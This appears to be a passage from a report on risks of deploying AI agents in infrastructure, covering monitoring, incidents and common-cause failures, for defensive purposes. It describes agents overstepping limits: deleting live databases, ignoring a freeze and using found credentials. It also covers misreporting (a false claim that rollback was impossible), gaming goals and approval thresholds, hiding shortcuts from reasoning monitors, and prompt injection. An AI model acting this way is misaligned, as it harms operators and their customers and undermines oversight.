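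If those signs reflect the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other runs.

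Other training methods can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) describes a model trained with a common penalty that keeps it close to its earlier behaviour and isn't aimed at shortcuts. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described solving the problem properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

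Future models may also do less of their reasoning in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual sequence of steps.

An operator therefore has good reason to stop an agent whose reasoning describes a harmful plan, but reasoning that looks innocent is weak evidence that the agent is safe. The operator can ask the vendor whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning text, but may have to take the answer on trust. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has doubts about how well even one leading developer monitors its own models.

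### How delay multiplies the damage

Once an agent starts making wrong changes, the number it makes depends on its speed and on how long people or software take to react:

unwanted changes = rate of action × (time to detect + time to stop)

Suppose that staff need 30 minutes to notice a problem and 15 to stop the agent. An agent that adjusts a pump twice an hour makes

2 × 0.75 = 1.5 unwanted changes.

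An agent that changes the settings of cloud servers 60 times a minute makes

60 × 45 = 2,700.

To limit the fast agent to the same 1.5 changes, the operator would have to detect and stop it within a second and a half, which no person could do.

Shortening only the detection time or only the stopping time may not help much. If software detects the fault in one minute but an engineer still needs 15 minutes to stop the agent, the total is 960 seconds. If software also stops the agent within ten seconds of detection, the total falls to 70 seconds. But with automatic stopping, a false alarm interrupts the service, and an agent that stops halfway through a job can leave equipment in a bad state.

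The formula assumes that every change is wrong. If only one in ten is, there are fewer bad changes per minute, but the problem usually takes longer to notice. Random checks have a similar limit. If staff review one action in a hundred, an agent working at any speed will take 100 wrong actions on average before they review one. The number of wrong actions also doesn't measure how severe they are.

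### Remedies and their limits

The most trustworthy check on an agent is a measurement that doesn't pass through it. If the agent reports that it has filled a tank, a separate gauge wired directly to the control room can show whether it did. A bank can similarly compare the agent's payments with the records of the bank that received them. But a gauge shows only the physical result, often after the harm has begun, and it needs to measure something useful. At FirstEnergy, the few charts wired directly to instruments kept working all afternoon, but they mostly showed the grid's frequency, which revealed little about the lines. AEP's independent information was correct, but the operator dismissed it. Staff therefore need a rule requiring them to investigate when two sources disagree, even if their own screens look fine.

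The monitor should also send a regular signal that it is working, and a separate device should sound an alarm if the signal stops. A signal that shows only that the program is running would not have helped FirstEnergy, whose diagnostics already showed that. A better check is to send a harmless fake fault through the whole chain every few minutes and confirm that the alert appears. The separate device can also fail, so it should be as simple as possible, such as a timer that a person tests at the start of each shift. A fake fault tests only one path, so the alarm for a different kind of fault might still be broken.

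Rate limits reduce the first term in the delay formula. If the operator capped the fast agent at 20 changes an hour, it would make 15 unwanted changes in 45 minutes instead of 2,700. The cap would also slow the agent in a real emergency that needed 500 changes at once, so staff need a way to raise it that the agent cannot use. The operator also has to limit the combined changes of all its agents, because 50 agents capped at 20 changes an hour each can still make 1,000 an hour in total.

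Logs help only if the agent can't alter them. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to change files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. Even a protected log can contain an agent's false report, so it should record what the pump or server received as well as what the agent said it sent.

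Software can then compare the two records and flag any gap between the agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. It can read far more than people can, but if it uses the same model as the agent, both may make the same mistake.

Too many alerts can cause staff to miss a real failure. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and that the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would get about 100 false alerts for each real one and would soon stop reading them carefully. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further errors. A utility could send an immediate alert only when someone has to act within the hour, and put everything else in a daily report. Drift rarely looks urgent on any particular day, so it would usually appear only in that report, and someone has to be responsible for reading it.

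## How an agent with valid permissions does harm

A server or control system normally checks whether the sender of a command has permission, not whether the command is sensible. An agent can therefore do a lot of damage without breaking an access rule, and monitoring software may find nothing to flag because a harmful command can look exactly like a legitimate one.

An agent with valid permissions could do harm at the invented water utility in four ways. It could misread the situation, for example by taking a burst main for a faulty gauge. It could meet its stated goal in a way nobody wanted, such as cutting the electricity bill by letting the tanks run almost dry. It could mistake the live plant for a test copy and experiment on it. Or an outsider could misdirect it, perhaps with a hidden instruction in a supplier's email.

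Most of the public evidence comes from software companies. In two well-known incidents, an agent deleted a live database. In a third, an agent reportedly deleted part of a cloud service, though Amazon disputes this account.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with it in July 2025. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

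The agent had permission to change the live data because the app had only one database, for both experiments and real records. Lemkin hadn't realised this. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands.

Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes at the time. But the freeze was only an instruction in a chat, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin complained online about this on 20 July, and that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

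The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. TechTarget reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documents. The lack of access explains why the agent didn't know a rollback was possible, but not why it so confidently said otherwise. Operators should keep recovery instructions where staff can find them without asking the agent that caused the damage.

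Replit has since separated the development and live databases. According to Replit's documentation, its agent can't modify the live database and reads from a copy. The agent can still restructure the development database, and those changes reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection depends partly on how carefully the user reads the warning.

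### Nine seconds at PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing. The founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

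The agent found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete live data. The agent's single command deleted the live database in nine seconds.

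Nobody at PocketOS had meant to give the agent this power. But the agent could read the file, so in practice

real permissions = permissions granted ∪ permissions of every credential it can find.

An audit of the agent's own account would have missed the second part.

Railway and Crane disagree about the token. Crane says Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but its process for creating a token didn't make clear which to pick, and the easiest choice gave more access than the job required. A token restricted to the staging environment should have blocked the deletion.

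The missing barrier was a 48-hour delay. Railway kept a volume's data for that long when a person deleted it through the website, in case they changed their mind. When a program sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately and permanently. Railway had documented this difference, and an employee explained it in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April.

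PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation fits what happened but doesn't prove what caused it, because a model produces such explanations afterwards from the record of the conversation.

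Railway's ordinary backups had disappeared along with the volume, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

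Railway eventually recovered all the data. Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Even so, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The withdrawal test depends on how soon staff can use a backup, not on whether one exists. Direct requests to Railway now get the same 48-hour delay, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

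### Kiro and the AWS interruption, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary. The newspaper's sources, four people familiar with the matter, also said Kiro's work hadn't needed the approval that a human engineer's usually would, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

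Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident. It made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

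The two accounts are mostly compatible. Misconfigured access would explain why Kiro could delete the environment, and the Financial Times describes what Kiro did with that access. In its statement, Amazon doesn't address the reported decision to delete or how engineers restored the service.

Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake. But agents act far more often than people do. Suppose that an engineer and an agent each make one destructive mistake in every 100,000 actions. An engineer who takes 50 actions a day would make one in

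100,000 / 50 = 2,000 working days,

or about eight years. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would make one every 20 days. Access settings that caused little trouble for years can therefore become dangerous when an agent inherits them, even if the agent is just as careful as the staff.

### What carries over to power and water

None of these incidents was a power or water failure. The companies lost bookings, business contacts and a billing tool, and two of the three losses turned out to be recoverable. A plant also has protections that PocketOS lacked, such as hardwired interlocks that can block a dangerous command from any sender. The incidents became public because a customer complained or a journalist found sources, so they are weak evidence of how often agents do this kind of damage.

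Agents in critical infrastructure could gain power the same way these agents did. A water utility's file server might hold an old maintenance script with the password for its SCADA system. An agent with permission only to read files could find the password, as Cursor's agent found the token, and that would give it write access to the system. The guarded boundary between the business network and the plant might still stop the agent, unless the script was written to cross it.

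Banks, telecoms and cloud providers are more directly exposed, since their data and servers are themselves the service.

### Meeting the goal in an unwanted way

An agent can also do harm even when it interprets its situation correctly. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent whose operator tells it to maximise a system's uptime. Security updates require reboots, which count as downtime, so the agent disables the updates. The agencies call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent follows the instruction as written but defeats its purpose.

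Some invented numbers show why an operator may be slow to notice. Suppose that a server reboots for ten minutes every month. That is 120 minutes a year, or about 0.02% of the time, and by skipping the updates the agent can report perfect uptime. Now suppose that an unpatched server has an extra one-in-ten chance each year of an attack that stops it for three days. The expected loss is

0.1 × 4,320 minutes = 432 minutes a year,

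which is far more than the 120 minutes saved. But in nine years out of ten no such attack comes, and the agent's record looks better than that of an agent that installed every update.

In a low-stakes case in August 2026, an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which cited a news report. The user got the bookings they had asked for, but the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. Similarly, an agent managing a water network could harm one district while serving another if its goal covered only the second.

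Operators can reduce this risk by writing better goals, but they can't foresee every shortcut. It is more reliable to keep any requirements the goal leaves out beyond the agent's control. For example, the uptime agent might choose which hour of the night to install an update, while a separate system that it can't change makes sure the update happens that week. ASD's ACSC also recommends testing agents specifically for such shortcuts. Engineers can start by identifying the easiest harmful way for an agent to improve its metric, then checking whether it has permission to do that.

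### Mistaking a real system for a test

Developers test models' hacking abilities by asking them to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models doing such exercises gained access to real organisations' systems. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left a connection open. All four tests came from the same outside partner.

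The models responded differently to evidence that they were acting on real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while putting a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the test from earlier points.

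Anthropic had said in July that these were closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It now thinks that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote, and that they showed two kinds of misaligned behaviour: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

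Anthropic also found that the models never pursued goals outside the exercise, worked with other agents or hid what they had done. The company considers the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. It has an interest in that conclusion, but it has given the nonprofit METR wide access to investigate independently. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, in which their models entered outside companies' systems during tests, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

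In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation. It also found that monitors designed to read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the original incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the events as not real. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

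For an infrastructure operator, the danger is in the trial stage. The water utility tests its agent on a simulated plant and may tell the agent that the plant is simulated, to encourage it to try things. If one of the test tools still has the address of a live pump, the agent could experiment on the town's water. The test environment should therefore have no network path to the real plant and no credentials that work there, and engineers should confirm before each test that an attempt to connect to the real plant fails.

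Telling the agent which systems it may touch also helps, but none of Anthropic's four prompts did this. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. PocketOS's agent made a milder version of the same mistake when it assumed that a command sent from staging would affect only staging.

### Instructions from an outsider

Unlike a conventional program, which keeps its instructions apart from the data it works on, a language model receives both as text. It has no fully reliable way to tell an operator's order from a sentence in an email that looks like one. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides such a sentence in something the agent will read. ASD's ACSC warns that a phishing email could get an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware. Web pages, documents and descriptions of outside tools can also carry hidden instructions.

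The attacker gains whatever powers the agent has. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because a trusted deputy uses its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose a contractor can file maintenance tickets at the water utility but can't control any equipment. The agent can do both. If the contractor files a ticket asking for pump 4 to be stopped immediately for repairs, the agent may stop it, and the contractor has in effect controlled the pump. The contractor might be an attacker or might just have typed the wrong number. Either way, the log shows a trusted agent taking a permitted action, which can delay detection.

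One remedy is to give each request the permissions of the person who made it, as in Microsoft's system, where an agent never has more access than the person it acts for. The contractor's ticket could then lead to a recommendation but not a command. An email from a stranger should carry no permissions. The operator also has to check permissions at every action, because an approval stored when the agent started may no longer be valid.

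Another remedy is to split the work between two agents. One reads the tickets and passes on only a pump number and a requested time, and the other decides what to do without ever seeing the original text. Very little of a hidden instruction can then reach the second agent, although a malicious ticket could still name the wrong pump. Software that filters out suspicious text catches some attacks, but ASD's ACSC expects such input controls to reduce the risk only partly.

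### The Binance theft, October 2026

Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, partly through one of the exchange's own AI tools. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the account Binance published on 3 November.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a Binance engineer through a job-hunting site. At the end of a second interview, the engineer downloaded an "assignment" containing malicious code onto a work computer. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, through which they compromised the machines of two more engineers. One of those machines held a token for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers used the token to run a script on Binance's systems, and within four minutes the exchange's online wallets had sent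 out hundreds of millions of coins.

Binance has not explained how the attackers used the tool against its staff. They may have used prompt injection, or simply used the tool as the first engineer could have. The second explanation is simpler, and no filter for hidden text would have stopped an attack of that kind. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had access to more than it should have.

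Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the new element in the Binance hack was the victim's use of AI, not the attackers' (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other steps, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and an over-broad permission, were familiar, and "none of it required a model", he said. He believes the hack is the first large incident in which the public record even raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI.

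Segal's point is sound, but the AI tool may not have been decisive. The attackers had already spent months targeting Binance's engineers and might have reached the other two machines some other way. The deployment token gave them access to the wallets, and Binance could have restricted it whether or not the company used AI. The tool did add another route between employees' computers, and an operator that gives an agent access to many machines creates the same kind of route.

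### Which barriers help

No single barrier deals with all four ways an agent can misuse its permissions. The table shows which ones help most in each case.

| What goes wrong | Barriers that help most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the situation | Least privilege, reversible actions and separate backups | The agent makes a bad change within its permissions, and nobody notices until the time to undo it has passed |
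| It meets the goal in an unwanted way | Hard limits outside the model on whatever the goal leaves out | Engineers overlook a shortcut |
| It mistakes a real system for a test | A test environment with no path to live systems and no working credentials for them | A configuration error opens a path |
| An outsider misdirects it | The requester's own permissions, and approval for irreversible steps | The same false message fools the person who approves |

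Least privilege means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs. It comes closest to a general remedy, because it limits the damage whatever the cause. At PocketOS, the token would have been able to change domains and nothing else. Because agents can use credentials they find, least privilege also means removing old passwords and tokens from any machine where an agent runs, and replacing them with ones that expire within hours.

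An agent with narrow permissions often has to stop and ask, which tempts staff to grant broader ones. An operator can reduce these interruptions by watching which permissions the agent uses during its trial and granting those from the start of deployment.

ASD's ACSC goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out letting an agent control a pump, even within fixed limits. The advice is a reasonable default for a general-purpose agent that reads outside email. It seems too strict for an agent with one narrow tool, hard limits and a tested fallback, though an operator that departs from it should be able to explain why.

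A delayed deletion helps only if someone notices in time. Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company whose staff returned on Monday would have missed the window. Replit allows seven days to recover a deleted database, which is long enough to cover a weekend but may be too short for a table that accountants open once a quarter. The delay also helps only if the agent has no permission to shorten it.

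Backups need to be somewhere the agent's credentials don't work, preferably with a different provider. If the agent deletes the live data, the company then loses whatever has changed since the last surviving backup. For PocketOS, that would have been three months of bookings if Railway hadn't found the missing data. Staff should also practise restoring from a backup, since the first attempt often reveals a missing password or a copy that nobody can read.

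An operator needs a person's approval for steps that nobody can undo, and the agent must not be able to supply it. Asking the user to type "delete" won't work, because the agent can type it. An email confirmation fails if the agent can read the inbox. Approval on a separate phone is better, as long as the request shows what the command will affect. An engineer at PocketOS might have approved the deletion after seeing only the volume's identification number, but almost certainly not after seeing that the volume held the live database and that customers had made bookings in it a minute earlier.

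## How one failure sets off others

The deletion at PocketOS hurt one company and its customers. A failure in infrastructure can spread further, because each service supplies others and services that look separate often share parts.

A single fault can cause several failures in two ways. In a cascading failure, one part of a system fails and shifts its load onto its neighbours, which fail in turn, as Ohio's power lines did in 2003. In a common-cause failure, the fault disables several systems directly, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did.

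In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand splits a common cause into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the others failed too. For example, two pressure sensors on the same pipe tap both fail when solids plug the tap. Looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same software, the same maintenance crew or the same room. The failures needn't happen at the same time. Damp air in a room can ruin its gas detectors one by one over a long period, and staff who replace each detector as it fails may never suspect the air. Similarly, ten utilities that run the same AI model could discover the same flaw months apart, when each has its first burst main.

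### Tight coupling and normal accidents

In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly follows the last, with little slack between them. A water tank loosens the coupling between a pump and the town, since the pump can stop for hours before anyone runs short. A power grid has far less slack because supply has to match demand second by second.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that tight coupling is most dangerous in complex systems, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. Dams are tightly coupled but fairly simple, while universities are complex, but a problem in one department rarely stops the others. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators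 misread the state of the reactor and cut back the cooling water it needed. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. He also warned that each added safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which all ran dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Crews there trained constantly and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. The Berkeley group called these high-reliability organisations and concluded that good organisation can make up for a hazardous design.

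In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents, including some that extra safety measures had helped cause, and mostly sided with Perrow. Both theories are hard to refute, though, because a clean record can come from skill or luck, and Perrow offered no precise measure of complexity.

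The Berkeley group's case is somewhat weaker for AI agents, because the crews it studied had years of practice with equipment that changed slowly. An operator that gets a new model every few months can't build up the same experience. Perrow's preferred remedy, loosening the coupling, helps whichever theory is right. A water utility could do this simply by keeping more water in its tanks.

### The beta factor

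The usual way to put a number on common-cause failure is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that hit all the redundant components together. If each of two agents fails with probability p, then approximately

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose that each agent fails once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, β is zero and both fail together

0.01² = 0.0001 of the time, or once in 10,000 demands.

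If a tenth of the failures are shared, the result is

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about once in 900.

Nearly all of that comes from the shared part. A third agent of the same kind would lower the figure only to about 1 in 1,000, and no number of further copies would bring it below that.

Engineers using the international safety standard IEC 61508 estimate β with a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions, covering matters such as physical separation, different technology and staff training. According to Rausand, the answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the decision-making logic of a safety instrumented system, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Those ranges apply to equipment that engineers have tried to keep apart. The formula assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit, so it can't describe a fault that disables only two of three agents.

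### Using one model to check another

A utility might ask a second copy of its agent's model to approve each action. The checker fails when it approves an action that the agent got wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta-factor model to this arrangement and assume that 90% of the misses are shared when both come from the same model family. With the same failure rates as before,

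0.009 + 0.001² ≈ 0.009, or about once in 111 demands.

On its own, the agent fails 1% of the time. On these figures, the checker catches 10% of the agent's errors, whereas an independent checker would catch 99%.

The 90% is an assumption, but experiments support the direction of the effect. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a checker that accepts 20% of another model's errors would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

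A second copy of the same model can still catch some errors, partly because the model gives different answers on different runs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two fresh reviews by the model that had produced the originals found 42.7% of the errors, while one of its reviews combined with one by another developer's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Planted errors may also be easier for a model to spot than its own habitual mistakes.

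Choosing different models helps less than their brand names suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors.

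Shared failures were a problem in software before AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. Later theorists explained that this happens because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

Having several models vote protects an operator that doesn't know which one is best. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models extract the hazard statements for chemicals from an official database. The weakest model failed 30 times in 90 runs, the vote failed once, and the best model never failed. But the program that counts the votes is a single point of failure. If it failed 5% of the times it was used, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the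 second-best model. The test covered only nine chemicals.

None of these experiments involved pumps or power lines, so an operator should measure how often the agent and its checker make the same mistakes on its own work. It can replay old cases in which the agent was wrong and count how many of those errors the checker approves. Agreement on live cases is much weaker evidence, because two models also agree when they make the same mistake. A flow limit in a PLC will usually be a more independent check than any second model, because it shares neither the agent's model nor its training data.

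### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of an automated program at AWS interfered with each other and made a database unreachable. No AI agent was involved. The trouble spread through the company's services in northern Virginia for more than 14 hours. Streaming and music services failed, and the messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

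The database, DynamoDB, supports many of AWS's other services as well as customers' applications. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book, which returns the addresses of machines that share out the requests. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two programs, the Planner and the Enactor, kept these addresses up to date. The Planner regularly wrote a new list of addresses, or plan. Three copies of the Enactor, running in separate groups of data centres, put the plans into effect. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use.

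Shortly before 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, events happened in an unlucky order:

1. One Enactor ran into unusual delays, and the Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
2. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans everywhere, then began deleting plans that were much older.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
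4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database.

The record was now empty, and the system was in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand. Running three Enactors protected AWS against losing one, but all three could change the same record. This redundancy made the collision possible, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind.

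Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Most of the event still lay ahead.

| Service | What went wrong | Recovery, 20 October, Pacific time |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Empty address record | 2:40 a.m. |
| EC2, which rents out virtual servers | Expired leases, then a backlog of network settings | 1:50 p.m. |
| Network load balancers | Health checks failed on servers that had no working network yet | 2:09 p.m. |
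| Lambda, which runs customers' code on request | The database, then the load balancers and a shortage of new servers | 2:15 p.m. |
| Redshift, which analyses data | The database, then no new servers to replace old ones | 4:05 a.m. on 21 October |

The long delay began with EC2. Customers' existing virtual servers kept running, but the program that manages the physical machines holds a lease on each one and has to renew it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Leases ran out during the night. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, and the program stopped making progress. AWS had no procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers cut the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and by 5:28 every lease was restored.

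New servers could now start, but another backlog delayed their network settings until 10:36. The load balancers began sending work to servers that had no connection yet. They marked these servers unhealthy and removed them, then put them back when the next check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity out of service. Engineers turned the failover off at 9:36.

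Some backups failed in ways their designers hadn't expected. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned. It was also designed to cope if a system holding account data didn't respond, but that system returned incorrect responses instead, which locked customers out of the support centre. Some Redshift users elsewhere in the world couldn't log in for about an hour and a half because their requests depended on a service in Virginia.

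AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. Its other promised changes mostly make it harder for one failure to cause another. One limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and another slows incoming work as a queue grows. An operator with hundreds of agents needs similar limits, because otherwise the agents may all start on the missed work at once after an outage.

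### Groups of agents

Operators are beginning to divide work among several agents that pass results to each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways in which these groups can fail even if each agent works acceptably alone. It covers only agents that a single organisation controls. Its cases are invented, so they illustrate possible failures but don't measure how often they happen.

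In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes an elementary mistake and the others build on it. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that misreads 10.5K on a chart as 105K, after which other agents order materials, book overtime and hire trucks. At the water utility, the same mistake in a demand forecast could lead one agent to fill every tank, another to buy too much electricity and a third to postpone repairs. A person would probably have questioned a tenfold jump, and a simple range check between agents would catch it too.

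Communication failures arise when agents use the same word differently. In one case from the paper, an agent that manages a power grid reports after an outage that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but can't yet carry a full load. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. A message in a fixed format, such as one that gives the maximum load in megawatts, would make this misunderstanding less likely.

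Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for common-cause failure in a group of agents. For example, five agents at a bank look for fraud from different angles, but all are built on the same base model. When criminals find a phrasing that the model misreads, all five approve the payments, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

Conformity bias, in which agents influence each other's answers, also produces false agreement. If one agent at a grid control centre confidently blames an alarm on a faulty sensor, the others may adopt its explanation. Having each agent record its answer before it sees the others' answers reduces this bias, but it doesn't correct a blind spot they all share.

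The last two problems concern coordination. An agent may fail to account for the information other agents have or what they are about to do, which Reid and colleagues call a deficient theory of mind. Two agents at the water utility could each respond to low pressure by starting a pump, and together raise the pressure enough to burst a pipe. Agents can also have conflicting goals. In the paper's example, one agent's goal is to keep shelves full and another's is to save cash. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into lots of $9,999. At the utility, an agent meant to keep a tank full and one meant to save electricity could switch the same pump on and off until it wears out.

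### Should agents respond first?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026), software engineer Boris Tane argues that agents should take over the first response to computer failures. Because engineers' attention is limited, he says, companies set alarms to wake them only rarely, and so ignore small warning signs until these become outages. In his view, an agent can investigate thousands of weak signals, test several explanations at once and close the false alarms. It would fix what it could and call a person only for a problem it couldn't solve, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a company on this idea.

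In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, accepts that agents will often succeed. He worries that they will one day face an incident too complex for them and not realise it. Their first attempted repair would make things worse, and they would then try others. When people finally joined, they would have to deal with the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and perhaps agents still making changes. Hochstein can imagine engineers fighting the agents for control. He expects better models to be harder to predict, because they will be more complex without becoming more like people.

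The two disagree mainly about repairs that run without approval. Many of Tane's repairs would be proposed code changes that an engineer accepts or rejects, as at Anthropic, where people merge and deploy the fixes.

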